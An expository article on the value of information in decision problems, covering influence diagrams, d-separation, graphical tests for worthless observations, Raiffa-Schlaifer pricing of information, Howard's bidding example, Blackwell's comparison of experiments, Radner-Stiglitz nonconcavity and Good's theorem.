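# Value of information in decision graphs: when an observation can help a decision-maker

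## Decision problems as graphs, and what makes an observation valuable

In decision analysis, the study of how to choose well when outcomes are uncertain, the value of information is the best average payoff a decision-maker can get if she sees something before choosing, minus the best she can get without seeing it. This value usually depends on how likely each outcome is and how much she cares about it. But some problems have a structure that makes an observation worthless whatever those probabilities and preferences are, and a graph with arrows for what influences what is enough to show this. Since the 1980s, decision analysts, statisticians and AI researchers have worked on tests that identify these cases.

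In the smallest case, X is the side on which a fair coin landed, D is a call of heads or tails, and U, the utility (a number for how good the outcome is), is 1 if the call matches the coin and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who sees the coin before calling can match it and get 1 every time. Someone who calls without seeing it, choosing heads with probability *q*, wins with probability 0.5*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*), which is 0.5 for every *q*, so she gets 0.5 on average. Seeing X is therefore worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, and Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, both work through this game.

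### Influence diagrams

An influence diagram represents a decision problem as a directed graph without cycles, meaning that no path along the arrows leads from a node back to itself. Chance nodes stand for things outside the decision-maker's control, decision nodes for her choices, and utility nodes, which have no outgoing arrows, for what she cares about.

Shachter's *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* gives the example of a traveller who must put down a deposit on a vacation activity, D, after seeing a long-range weather forecast, X. Her satisfaction, U, depends on the activity and on the actual weather, W. The arrows are W → X, because the weather bears on the forecast; X → D, because she reads the forecast before she pays; and W → U and D → U. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the node's probabilities can depend on the variable at the tail. An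 arrow into a decision is an information link, which means that she will have seen the variable at the tail by the time she chooses. As Shachter points out, a good decision depends on everything in the diagram, including the probabilities and utilities, and not only on the variables with information links to it.

According to *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, influence diagrams date from the mid-1970s and replaced awkward manipulations of decision trees. A tree needs a branch for every way things could turn out, so it grows exponentially with the number of variables, while a diagram needs only one node per variable. The order of a tree's branches also fixes who knows what and when. A diagram shows this separately through its links, so W can be upstream of D without implying that the traveller knows the weather when she pays. In *Influence Diagrams*, a reprint of the paper that introduced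 the form to most readers, Howard and Matheson (2005) wanted a description that a computer could process and people without technical training could follow.

The graph alone leaves two things open. One is the numbers. A compatible model supplies them: a finite range of values for each node, and for each chance and utility node a probability distribution given its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. The other is what the decision-maker does. A policy settles that with one decision rule for each decision, where a rule gives the choice, or the probabilities of the choices, for each thing she might observe. With both in place every event has a probability. For the vacation, the expected utility of a policy π is

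$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] = \sum_{w,x,d} P(w)\,P(x \mid w)\,\pi(d \mid x)\,U(w,d),$$

and solving the diagram means finding the π that makes this as large as possible. If there are several utility nodes, their sum counts. Randomising never helps a single decision-maker, so it is enough to search the rules that pick one option per observation, which is how *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams* (2026) sets up the search. With several decisions there is a further question of whether a later one can draw on everything seen earlier; some diagrams assume so, and the limited-memory kind draws a link for each thing remembered.

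The arrows between chance nodes need not run from cause to effect. In Shachter's example of a fuel tank and its gauge, an arrow in either direction can describe the same probabilities, but only the arrow from tank to gauge gives the right answer about what happens when somebody tampers with the gauge. The probabilities are enough for working out the value of information, and Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) note in *Agent Incentives* that their results on it hold for diagrams with no causal reading. Arrows out of a decision, however, are causal, because the traveller's choice is supposed to affect whatever lies downstream of it.

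### The value of an observation

Take a model and an observation X. Solve the model once with the link X → D and once without it. The value of information is the difference:

$$\mathrm{VoI}(X) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}^{X \to D}[U] \;-\; \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}^{X \not\to D}[U].$$

Each term is maximized separately, so the decision-maker who can't see X uses the best policy available without it. The difference therefore compares two optimal policies, rather than measuring the loss from removing X from a policy that relied on it. The same formula applies to a variable she does not currently see, once a link is added from that variable to D. X must not lie downstream of D, because the new link would then create a cycle. In one of Shachter's examples, a patient with suspected encephalitis chooses a treatment, and no link can run from her recovery to that choice because the choice affects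 her recovery.

An observation whose value is above zero in a given model is material in that model. Shachter (2016), in *Decisions and Dependence in Influence Diagrams*, describes materiality as the case where observing a variable first affects the choice and thereby improves it. The link to the choice is easy to see with numbers. Suppose the traveller can hike or visit museums, and gets 1 for hiking in fine weather or museums in rain and 0 otherwise. Suppose fine weather and rain are equally likely and the forecast is right 80% of the time. Without it she gets 0.5. If she follows it she gets 0.8, so the forecast is worth 0.3, and knowing the weather itself would be worth 0.5. (Decision analysts call the 0.5 the value of perfect information and the 0.3 the value of sample information.)

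If the holiday is instead in a place with fine weather nine days in ten, and the forecast is as accurate as before, she can get an expected 0.9 by hiking regardless of the forecast. A forecast of rain makes rain more likely, but fine weather is still more likely than rain: the probability of fine weather with a mistaken forecast of rain is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the probability of rain with a correct forecast is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The forecast therefore never changes her choice to hike, so its value is zero, even though it is informative about the weather, which she cares about.

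The value can't be negative here, because a decision-maker who has X can always ignore it. That argument fails in some situations where other people respond to what she knows. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) uses the ratio of the two maxima instead of their difference. For the coin, the ratio would be 2.

The value of an observation also depends on what else she observes. Suppose two fair coins land and she bets on whether they match. Seeing only the first coin is worth nothing, because the odds stay even. If she already sees the second coin, seeing the first is worth 0.5. Another observation can also make one redundant, since someone who already sees a coin in a mirror gains nothing by looking at it directly. So the value of X always depends on which other links are present.

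### Reading independence from arrows

To show from the graph alone that X is worthless, we need a way to tell from the graph that X adds no information about U. Two variables are independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. Every path is built from three small patterns of arrows, and Shachter gives an everyday example of each.

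In a chain A → B → C, observing A can help predict C only if B is unobserved. For example, a stock's value yesterday can help predict its value tomorrow. But drawing no arrow from yesterday to tomorrow means that today's value contains everything from the past that matters for tomorrow's. Anyone who knows today's value then learns nothing more about tomorrow's from yesterday's.

In a fork, A ← B → C, the middle variable is a common cause. For example, when several companies estimate the value of an oil lease and bid accordingly, their bids are correlated because they all depend on the lease's true value. Given that value, the bids are independent, assuming no collusion. An earlier model of contract bidding had the arrows wrong and implied that a company that knew its own bid could learn nothing about the value from its rivals' bids. But winning is evidence of having bid too much, and Shachter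 reports that the mistake cost oil companies many millions of dollars on Gulf Coast leases before analysts found it in 1971.

In a collider, A → B ← C, the opposite happens, and observing B connects A and C. A woman visiting a friend starts to sneeze, and either a cold or her allergy to cats could be the cause. The two are unrelated until the sneezing is observed, but then evidence for one makes the other less likely, because it already accounts for the sneezing. Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice's *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000) calls this effect "explaining away". Evidence of the collider has the same effect as observing the collider itself. If nobody had seen her sneeze but she had left a trail of used tissues, the tissues would connect the cold and the allergy for whoever found them.

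The general rule, d-separation, puts the three patterns together. A path is any sequence of arrows joined end to end, whichever way they point, and a collider on a path is a node where two of its arrows meet head to head. Take a set Z of observed variables. Z blocks a path if either of these holds:

- some node on the path is in Z and is not a collider on that path;
- some collider on the path is outside Z, and so are all its descendants.

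A path that Z does not block is active. Z d-separates A from B if it blocks every path between them. Otherwise, A and B are d-connected given Z.

The sneezing visitor also notices scratches on the furniture. The path from her cold to the scratches is cold → sneezing ← allergy ← cat → scratches. Before she sneezes, the collider at "sneezing" blocks this path, so the scratches don't change the probability that she has a cold. After she sneezes, the path is active, and the scratches make a cold less likely because they suggest a cat. If she then sees the cat, which is the middle of a fork, this blocks the path again, and the scratches no longer affect the probability of a cold.

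Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013), in *d-Separation*, an online reissue of a paper from the late 1980s, state the theorem that Z d-separates A from B in a graph exactly when A and B are independent given Z in every distribution that fits the graph. If Z does not d-separate them, A and B are dependent given Z in at least one such distribution, so no other rule that uses only the arrows could correctly identify more independences. The result that d-separation implies independence goes back to *Causal Networks* (2013), and the converse to *On the Logic of Causal Models* (2013), both papers from 1988 that went online in 2013. The algorithm of Geiger and colleagues checks d-separation in a number of steps proportional to the number of arrows.

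### Two graphs, and what a test promises

A lottery has a different graph from the coin game. A friend rolls dice and tells the player a lucky number, X. The player picks a ticket, D, with or without following the advice, and the ticket determines her chance of a prize, U. The lottery graph is X → D → U. The coin graph has the same two arrows plus a third, X → U, because the payoff depends directly on the coin.

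In the lottery graph X is worthless in every compatible model. The only path from X to U is a chain through D, so D d-separates them. X and U may well be correlated overall, if the player tends to do as her friend suggests, but once the ticket is fixed the whisper has no further bearing on the prize. So the expected utility of ticket *d* is the same number, E[U | *d*], whatever the friend whispered, and a policy that listens to the friend earns

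$$\sum_x P(x) \sum_d \pi(d \mid x)\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d] \;\le\; \max_d \mathbb{E}[U \mid d].$$

The left side is a weighted average of numbers that are each at most the right side. The player can achieve the right side by ignoring her friend and buying the best ticket. The argument doesn't depend on any property of the dice, the tickets or the prizes, so it holds for all models.

The argument fails in the coin graph because D does not block the path X → U. The unblocked path alone doesn't prove that X can be useful, but the matching game does, because it is a model compatible with the graph and X has a value of 0.5 in that game.

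A graphical test takes the graph, with no numbers, and returns "worthless" or "not ruled out" for an observation. A test is sound if it returns "worthless" only for observations that are worthless in every compatible model, and complete if it returns "worthless" for all such observations. Either property is easy to get alone, since a test that never returns "worthless" is sound but useless, and one that always does is complete but often wrong.

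More sensible tests also fail. Carey and colleagues mention one that returns "worthless" whenever no directed path leads from D to U. It is sound, because information cannot improve a choice that doesn't affect the payoff, but it is incomplete, because in the lottery the ticket affects the prize and the whisper is still worthless. Another natural test returns "worthless" whenever no arrow runs directly from X to U. It is correct for the lottery but not for the vacation, where the forecast was worth 0.3 despite having no arrow to satisfaction, only the fork X ← W → U.

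A sound test for worthless observations saves work even when all the probabilities and payoffs are known, because it reduces the number of decision rules to compare. A yes/no choice has two deterministic rules with no observation and four with one yes/no observation. With five such observations there are 2³² rules, about 4.3 billion, and removing one worthless observation leaves 65,536.

Soundness and completeness need quite different proofs. Soundness is a claim about all models, and an argument like the one for the lottery can prove it. Proving completeness requires showing that every graph on which the test returns "not ruled out" has at least one model in which X raises the best expected utility. The completeness of d-separation isn't enough, as Everitt and colleagues point out, because it only guarantees a model in which U depends on X given D. In that model, X might change the spread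 of U but not its average, or change the average too little to affect the best choice, like the forecast in the sunny place.

Saying that a graph does not rule out value of information is therefore a weak claim, and the literature uses separate terms for the weak and strong claims. Everitt and colleagues write that a graph "admits" value of information for X if X has value in at least one model compatible with the graph, and they use "has" only for a single model. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) expresses the weak claim by calling a graph "compatible with an observation incentive".

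When a graph allows two variables to be dependent, they almost always are. Meek (2013), in *Strong Completeness and Faithfulness in Bayesian Networks*, a paper first published in 1995, proved that among the distributions that fit a graph, those with any independence beyond what d-separation implies have measure zero. Probabilities drawn at random from a smooth distribution would therefore have no chance of producing such an independence. The bet on two matching coins is an exception, since the first coin is independent of the match only because the second coin is exactly fair.

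The graph admits value for the traveller's forecast whatever the probabilities are, but the forecast is often worthless. Suppose the chance of fine weather and the accuracy of the forecast can each be any number between 0.5 and 1. The forecast is worthless whenever fine weather is at least as likely as a correct forecast, which is true for half of all the combinations, and small changes to the numbers mostly leave it worthless. Whether the traveller should pay for a forecast therefore depends on the probabilities at her destination.

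## Putting a price on an observation, 1950s and 1960s

If the traveller measures her satisfaction in money, the most she should pay for a forecast is its value of information. Statisticians and engineers worked out how to calculate this price in the 1950s and 1960s, before influence diagrams existed. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, decision theorists at Harvard Business School, gave the calculation its textbook form in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). They calculated separate prices for learning the truth and for seeing a sample that is only evidence about it.

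### Perfect and sample information

Let *s* be the unknown state of the world, such as the weather, and U(*s*, *d*) the payoff of choice *d* in that state. The expected value of perfect information is

$$\mathrm{EVPI} = \sum_s P(s)\,\max_d U(s,d) \;-\; \max_d \sum_s P(s)\,U(s,d).$$

In the first term the decision-maker learns *s* and then makes the best choice for it. In the second she has to make one choice that does as well as possible across all the states. If she can only see a sample X, the expected value of sample information is

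$$\mathrm{EVSI} = \sum_x P(x)\,\max_d \sum_s P(s \mid x)\,U(s,d) \;-\; \max_d \sum_s P(s)\,U(s,d).$$

The first term is harder to compute. For each result *x*, she updates the probabilities of the states with Bayes' rule, finds the best choice under the new probabilities, and weights its payoff by how likely *x* is. She has to do this for every possible result because she decides whether to pay before she knows the result. In large models, analysts usually estimate the term by simulation.

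Suppose a company can launch a product or drop it. Launching earns 100 if the market is good and loses 60 if it is bad, with equal probability, and dropping the product earns 0. Without further information, the company should launch, for an expected 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20. If it could learn the state of the market first, it would launch only if the market was good, for an expected 0.5 × 100 = 50. Perfect information is therefore worth 50 − 20 = 30.

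Suppose the company can run a survey that is right 80% of the time, whichever state the market is in. After a favourable result, the market is good with probability 0.8, and launching is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 60 = 68. After an unfavourable one, launching is worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 60 = −28, so the company drops the product and gets 0. Each result comes up half the time, so the company expects 34 with the survey, and the survey is worth 34 − 20 = 14. The survey changes the decision only when the result is unfavourable, so its value is also half the expected loss of 28 that the company avoids by not launching.

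A survey that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing. Launching after an unfavourable result still earns 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 60 = 4 on average, so the company launches whatever the result. If the survey is right with probability *a*, launching after an unfavourable result earns 100 − 160*a* on average, which is negative only when *a* is above 0.625. The survey is worth nothing up to that accuracy and 80*a* − 50 above it.

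Perfect information is worth 30 to this company, so it can turn down any market research that costs more than 30 without looking at the method. Raiffa and Schlaifer subtracted the cost of a sample from its expected value, called the result the expected net gain of sampling, and chose the sample size that maximized it. If the 80% survey costs 10, its expected net gain is 4.

The payoffs here are amounts of money, and the company cares only about their average. A decision-maker who dislikes risk must instead find the price at which buying the information gives her the same expected utility as going without it.

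### Why Howard rejected entropy

Claude Shannon developed a mathematical theory of information for communication in the 1940s, and it was well known by the 1960s. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is −Σ *p* log₂ *p* bits for outcomes with probabilities *p*. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a survey provides information to the extent that it is expected to reduce the entropy of the market.

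Ronald Howard, a Stanford engineer and one of the founders of decision analysis, argued in *Information Value Theory* (1966) that Shannon's entropy could not measure what information is worth because it depends only on probabilities. Howard pointed out that if someone is as likely to lose all his assets in the stock market as to have whale steak for supper, news of either event carries the same amount of information in Shannon's sense. He thought attempts to use Shannon's measure outside communication had mostly failed because a theory that ignores the consequences of outcomes cannot capture how much uncertainty about them matters to a decision-maker. The paper is reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984).

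The product launch illustrates his point. The 60% survey removes about 0.03 bits of uncertainty about the market and is worth 0. The 80% survey removes 0.28 bits and is worth 14. If every payoff were ten times as large, the surveys would remove the same number of bits, but the 80% survey would be worth 140.

### Howard's bidding problem

In Howard's main example, a company bids *b* for a contract without knowing the cost of the work, *c*, or the lowest rival bid, *r*. The cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the lowest rival bid anywhere between 0 and 2, and the two are independent. If *b* is below *r*, the company wins the contract and earns *b* − *c*. Otherwise it earns nothing.

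With no information, the company wins with probability (2 − *b*)/2 and the expected cost is 1/2, so its expected profit is

$$\frac{2-b}{2}\left(b-\frac12\right).$$

This is largest at *b* = 5/4, where it equals 3/8 × 3/4 = 9/32, or 27/96.

Howard then imagined a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who offers to reveal one or both of the unknowns. If the company learns its cost, it maximizes (2 − *b*)/2 × (*b* − *c*), which gives a bid of 1 + *c*/2 and a profit of ½(1 − *c*/2)². Averaged over all costs from 0 to 1, this is 7/24, or 28/96. If it learns the rival bid instead, it can win whenever it likes by bidding just below *r*, and it should do so when *r* is above its expected cost of 1/2. Its expected profit is then

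$$\int_{1/2}^{2} \frac12\left(r-\frac12\right)dr = \frac{9}{16} = \frac{54}{96}.$$

If it learns both, it bids just below *r* whenever *r* is above *c*, and the expected profit is

$$\int_0^1\!\int_c^2 \frac12\,(r-c)\,dr\,dc = \frac{7}{12} = \frac{56}{96}.$$

| What the company knows | Best bid | Expected profit | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5/4 | 27/96 | – |
| Its own cost | 1 + *c*/2 | 28/96 | 1/96 |
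| The lowest rival bid | Just below *r* if *r* > 1/2, otherwise none | 54/96 | 27/96 |
| Both | Just below *r* if *r* > *c*, otherwise none | 56/96 | 29/96 |

Knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost, although the rival bid's range is only twice as wide. Howard attributed the difference to what the company can do with each piece of information. If it knows the rival bid, it can decide whether it gets the contract. If it knows its cost, it can avoid contracts that would lose money, but it still has to guess what bid will win. The figures are also upper bounds on the value of any real source of information, because an accountant's estimate of the cost can't be worth more than knowing the cost exactly. Howard concluded that the company shouldn't hire cost accountants or production experts unless they charge well below 1/96, and he compared the clairvoyant to the Carnot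 engine, the ideal engine against which engineers judge real ones.

Each value is an average over everything the clairvoyant might reveal, and knowing more can turn out badly in a particular case. In a follow-up paper from 1967, Howard calculated the full distribution of the gain. Learning the cost makes no difference to the profit with probability 19/32 and reduces it with probability 7/32. For example, a company that learns its cost is 0.2 will bid 1.1 instead of 1.25. If the lowest rival bid is 1.5, it would have won with either bid, so it earns 0.15 less. Learning the rival bid doubles the expected profit but exposes the company to a loss with probability 1/16, when the cost exceeds its bid. Without any information, the company bids 1.25 and can never lose money, because the cost is at most 1. However, I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under standard assumptions, free information never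 lowers the expected payoff.

### Values that do not add up

In the bidding problem, the values of learning the cost alone and the rival bid alone add up to 1/96 + 27/96 = 28/96, which is less than the 29/96 for learning both. Learning the cost is therefore worth 1/96 to a company that knows neither and 2/96 to one that already knows the rival bid. Half of the 2/96 comes from rival bids between 1/2 and 1, where a company that doesn't know its cost would sometimes win a contract at a loss. The other half comes from rival bids below 1/2, where it would not bid even though its cost is sometimes lower than the rival's bid.

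The difference can be larger, as it was for the bet on two matching coins. In the launch example, the company could run two of the 60% surveys, which are worthless individually and have independent errors. If both are unfavourable, the market is good with probability 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), or about 0.31, and the company should drop the product. Both are unfavourable 26% of the time, and dropping the product in those cases saves 0.5 × 0.36 × 60 − 0.5 × 0.16 × 100 = 2.8, averaged over all survey results. The pair is therefore worth 2.8, but an analyst who priced the surveys one at a time would reject both.

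Two observations can also be worth less together than the sum of their separate values. Howard and Matheson's paper on influence diagrams shows both effects in one problem. The decision is whether to permit, restrict or ban a chemical that may cause cancer, and the unknowns are how carcinogenic it is and how much of it people are exposed to. Perfect information about both is worth $1.38 million, less than the sum of the two separate values. With imperfect tests the opposite happens. A laboratory test of carcinogenic activity is worth $0.24 million, and a test of exposure is worth nothing, because the best decision is to restrict the chemical whatever the result. Yet the two tests together are worth $0.46 million, because the exposure test becomes useful once the laboratory result has made the decision a close one.

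### Blackwell's comparison of observations

All these prices depend on the payoffs. In *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951), a paper given at a Berkeley symposium in 1950, the statistician David Blackwell had asked when one observation is at least as good as another for every decision-maker, whatever her payoffs. He described an observation by its probabilities in each state and called this an experiment. He took his criterion from H. F. Bohnenblust, Lloyd Shapley and S. Sherman, who called one experiment more informative than another if every expected loss attainable with the second is also attainable with the first, for every possible set of losses.

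Blackwell's condition is that the worse observation could be a noisy copy of the better one. Y is a garbling of X if there are probabilities *G*(*y* | *x*), the same in every state, such that

$$P(y \mid s) = \sum_x G(y \mid x)\,P(x \mid s) \quad \text{for all } y \text{ and } s.$$

The 60% survey is a garbling of the 80% survey because a company that has the 80% result can roll a die and reverse the result on a one or a two. The final result is then right with probability 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6, whichever state the market is in.

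Blackwell's theorem is that X is worth at least as much as Y in every decision problem exactly when Y is a garbling of X. One direction is easy to prove. If Y is a garbling of X, someone who sees X can produce a copy of Y by randomizing, then follow whatever rule she would have used for Y. This gives her the same expected payoff as seeing Y, so her best rule for X is at least as good.

The other direction requires finding, for any Y that is not a garbling of X, a decision problem in which Y is worth more. The garblings of X form a convex set, because a mixture of two garblings is also a garbling. If Y is outside this set, some table of numbers *v*(*s*, *y*) gives Y a higher total score than any garbling of X. Let the decision be to name one of the possible results *y*, with payoff *v*(*s*, *y*)/P(*s*). Someone who sees Y and names the result earns more on average than anyone who sees only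 X, because every rule for naming a *y* after seeing an *x* is a garbling of X. Completeness proofs for graphical tests require constructing similar examples, but the graph limits which models can be used.

In 1951 Blackwell proved the easy direction in general but the converse only for two states, and wrote that the general case was open. Sherman and Charles Stein proved the converse for experiments with finitely many outcomes. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a new proof without this restriction.

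Where the condition holds, a statistician can choose between observations without knowing the payoffs. In one of Blackwell's applications, she knows what share of a population has each of two traits, and wants to find out whether the traits are independent or occur together at some other specific rate. She can sample from four groups, the people with the first trait, without the first, with the second, or without the second, and check them for the other trait. Blackwell showed that she should take her whole sample from the smallest of these groups. If 10% of people have the first trait and 30% have the second, she should sample people with the first, whatever decision depends on the answer.

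### Why most pairs have no ranking

Usually neither observation is a garbling of the other. Suppose the company can choose between two surveys. The cautious survey is always favourable when the market is good, but also favourable half the time when the market is bad. The strict survey is always unfavourable when the market is bad, but also unfavourable half the time when the market is good. So an unfavourable result from the cautious survey proves that the market is bad, and a favourable result from the strict survey proves that it is good.

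With the payoffs above, the cautious survey is worth 15, because it prevents half of the bad launches, and the strict survey is worth 5. If a good market paid 60 and a bad one lost 100, the company would drop the product without a survey. The strict survey would then be worth 15, because it would identify half of the good markets without mistaking any bad market for a good one, and the cautious survey would be worth 5. Each survey is worth more than the other to some company, so by the theorem neither is a garbling of the other. When good and bad markets are equally likely, both surveys remove 0.31 bits of uncertainty, so entropy reduction doesn't distinguish them either.

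Blackwell gave a simple check for cases with two states and two possible results. X is more informative than Y if the range between the probabilities of a good market after X's two results contains the range for Y. The cautious survey gives probabilities of 0 or 2/3, and the strict survey gives 1/3 or 1. Neither range contains the other, so neither survey is more informative than the other. The 80% survey is more informative than the 60% survey because its range, 0.2 to 0.8, contains the range 0.4 to 0.6.

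Rankings are even rarer with three states. Suppose demand is low, medium or high, each with probability 1/3, and a strong test is positive with probability 0, 0.5 and 1 in these states. A weak test that is positive with probability 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 is a garbling of it. If we change the 0.6 to 0.61, the weak test is no longer a garbling, because any garbling of the strong test has a probability of a positive result at medium demand exactly halfway between those at low and high demand. So there must be a problem where the weak test is worth more. One example is a bet that wins 300 if demand is low or high and loses 600 if it is medium. Without a test, the bet is worth 0 on average. It is still worth 0 after either result of the strong test, so the strong test has no value. Taking the bet only when the weak test is positive earns (0.4 × 300 − 0.5 × 600 + 0.61 × 300)/3 = 1 on average.

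Blackwell's order also compares X and Y as alternatives, so it doesn't show whether Y is worth having in addition to X. The two independent 60% surveys have the same probabilities, so each is a garbling of the other, but having the second as well as the first still adds 2.8 in value.

According to QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, Morris DeGroot found an equivalent condition in 1962: X is at least as informative as Y exactly when it reduces expected uncertainty at least as much by every concave measure of uncertainty. Entropy is one such measure, so a garbling never removes more bits of uncertainty on average than the original observation. But an observation that removes more bits is not always worth more.

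### When a little information is worth nothing

Raising accuracy from 50% to 62.5% was worth nothing to the company with the product launch, although buyers of most goods get the most from the first unit. Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that this is a common pattern. They considered a family of observations indexed by θ, where θ = 0 gives no information and the probabilities of each result change smoothly as θ increases. Under their conditions, the marginal value of information at θ = 0 is zero, so if information is worth anything, its marginal value must rise over some range. Economists call this the nonconcavity of the value of information.

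Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, explain why. Let *d*₀ be the best choice without information and *q*(*x* | *s*, θ) the probability of result *x* in state *s*. Near θ = 0 the decision-maker still chooses something very close to *d*₀ after every result. Since *d*₀ was already the best choice, small adjustments to it have no first-order effect on her payoff, and only the change in the probabilities of the results is left:

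$$V'(0) = \sum_s P(s)\,U(s,d_0)\sum_x \frac{\partial q(x \mid s,\theta)}{\partial \theta}\Big|_{\theta=0} = 0.$$

The inner sum is zero because the probabilities of all the results always add up to 1. Changing those probabilities doesn't matter if she does the same thing after every result.

For example, suppose a forecaster has to guess a number that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and her penalty is the square of her error. Without information, she guesses 0 and her penalty is 1. With a signal that is right with probability (1 + θ)/2, her best guess is θ or −θ, and her average penalty is 1 − θ², so the signal is worth θ². A signal that is right 55% of the time is worth 0.01, and one that is right 60% of the time is worth 0.04, four times as much.

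As a result, the forecaster buys all or nothing if she pays a price *k* per unit of θ. Her net gain is θ² − *k*θ, which is largest at one end of the range, so she buys a perfect signal when *k* is below 1 and nothing when *k* is above 1. Measuring information by θ² instead would make its value proportional to the amount, but the first units would then cost the most, and her choice would be the same. Chade and Schlee list some consequences of the general result: nobody buys small quantities of information, demand jumps as the price changes, people tend to specialize in producing information, and some markets may have no competitive equilibrium.

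Chade and Schlee describe several ways the result can fail when its conditions don't hold. One is a tie between the options. If a bad launch lost 100 instead of 60, the company would be indifferent between launching and dropping the product, and a survey that was right 51% of the time would already be worth 1. Another is a signal that is rare but conclusive. Suppose the company runs a check that detects a bad market with probability θ and never gives a false alarm. With the original payoffs, this check is worth 30θ, so even a 1% chance of detection is worth 0.3. A measurement can also be conclusive if it is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in one state and between θ and 1 + θ in the other, because any reading outside the overlap reveals the state. In their example of this kind, the value of information rises from zero in proportion to θ.

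Measuring information by sample size can also avoid the problem. Economists often model a sample of size θ as a reading of *s*√θ plus normally distributed noise. The square root is infinitely steep at zero, so the first bit of sampling separates the states quickly, and several models of this kind have well-behaved demand for information. If the reading is *s*θ plus noise, as when a company learns about demand by moving its price a distance θ away from an uninformative price, the nonconcavity returns. Chade and Schlee also give a problem with normal sampling where the marginal value of a larger sample rises forever, which requires unbounded payoffs. They report that Giuseppe Moscarini and Lones Smith proved that, with finitely many states and choices, the marginal value of further observations eventually falls.

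In a later paper, *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, De Lara and Gilotte give a condition on the observation alone that makes the marginal value of information zero at no information for every decision-maker, whatever their payoffs. When the condition fails, the result also fails for some payoff function. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, finds that one natural measure of the amount of information makes its value concave everywhere, while another almost never does.

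## When a decision-maker does better not to know

A survey too weak to change the company's launch decision is worth nothing, but it does no harm, because the company can ignore it. This is the idea behind the theorem on free information that I. J. Good, a British statistician, published in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone who reasons with probabilities should make new observations. Others had made the argument earlier. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, credits Leonard Savage (1954) as well as Good, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

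### Good's theorem and its premises

Let E[U | *x*, *d*] be the expected utility of choice *d* when the observation X has the value *x*. The theorem is that

$$\sum_x P(x)\,\max_d \mathbb{E}[U \mid x,d] \;\ge\; \max_d \sum_x P(x)\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid x,d].$$

The left side is what she expects if she looks before choosing, and the right side is what she expects if she chooses now. Let *d*\* be the best choice now. After any result *x*, *d*\* is still one of her options, so the best choice given *x* is at least as good as *d*\* given *x*. Averaging over the results gives the inequality. The two sides are equal only if *d*\* is still a best choice after every result that can occur. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares the decision-maker to a government that wants to maximize total income and can set a separate tax regime for each state. The government can do at least as well as with one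 national regime, because it could choose the same regime everywhere.

Adding an information link X → D only enlarges the set of policies, so the best one can't get worse. This is the graph version of the point that the decision-maker can always ignore X. Ahmed and Salow call a close relative of this argument Conditionality: it is rational to make your act depend on the answer to a question whenever you can do so for free. You can do this without learning the answer yourself. For example, a bettor could program a computer to bet on heads or tails depending on what the coin is made of, and never find out the material.

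Looking and then choosing is a different activity from picking the best rule in advance. Good's theorem needs further premises to guarantee that they lead to the same result:

- Looking is free, and doesn't change the payoffs or how likely the different states are.
- She will learn exactly one of several mutually exclusive answers, and she updates on it with Bayes' rule.
- She has a single probability for each event, and these probabilities average in the usual way.
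- After looking, she maximizes expected utility, with the same utilities she has now.

Graves relaxed the second premise. Someone who glimpses a cloth in poor light may become more confident that it is green without becoming certain, and Graves proved the theorem for people who update on such evidence using the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule.

The first premise can fail even when nobody else is involved. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography who can first find out who the villain is. She would rather not, because knowing would make the novel less fun than the biography. A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that reading a novel with a known ending is a different act from reading it in suspense. On either description, the information leaves her worse off, even though she pays nothing for it.

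### When other people react

Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971) that public news can hurt everyone by destroying opportunities to share risk. Suppose two farmers live in different valleys, and next season's rain will reach exactly one valley, with equal probability. The farmer who gets rain will harvest 100 and the other nothing. Each farmer's utility is the square root of what he ends up with. If they agree now to split the harvest, each gets 50 for certain, for a utility of √50, or about 7.07.

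If a perfect forecast comes out before they sign, the farmer who will get rain has no reason to share. Before the forecast, each farmer therefore expects a utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. A certain harvest of 25 would be just as good, so to stop the forecast each would give up as much as half of the 50 he would get by sharing.

A farmer who sees the forecast in secret gains from it. He keeps his own harvest if he will get rain and signs the agreement if he won't, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7.07 = 8.54. But if his neighbour knows he has seen it, an offer to share will convince the neighbour that the rain is coming to the neighbour's valley, and he will refuse. Both then return to an expected utility of 5. The forecast is harmful because the neighbour responds to it. If the farmers had signed a binding agreement first, the forecast would have changed nothing.

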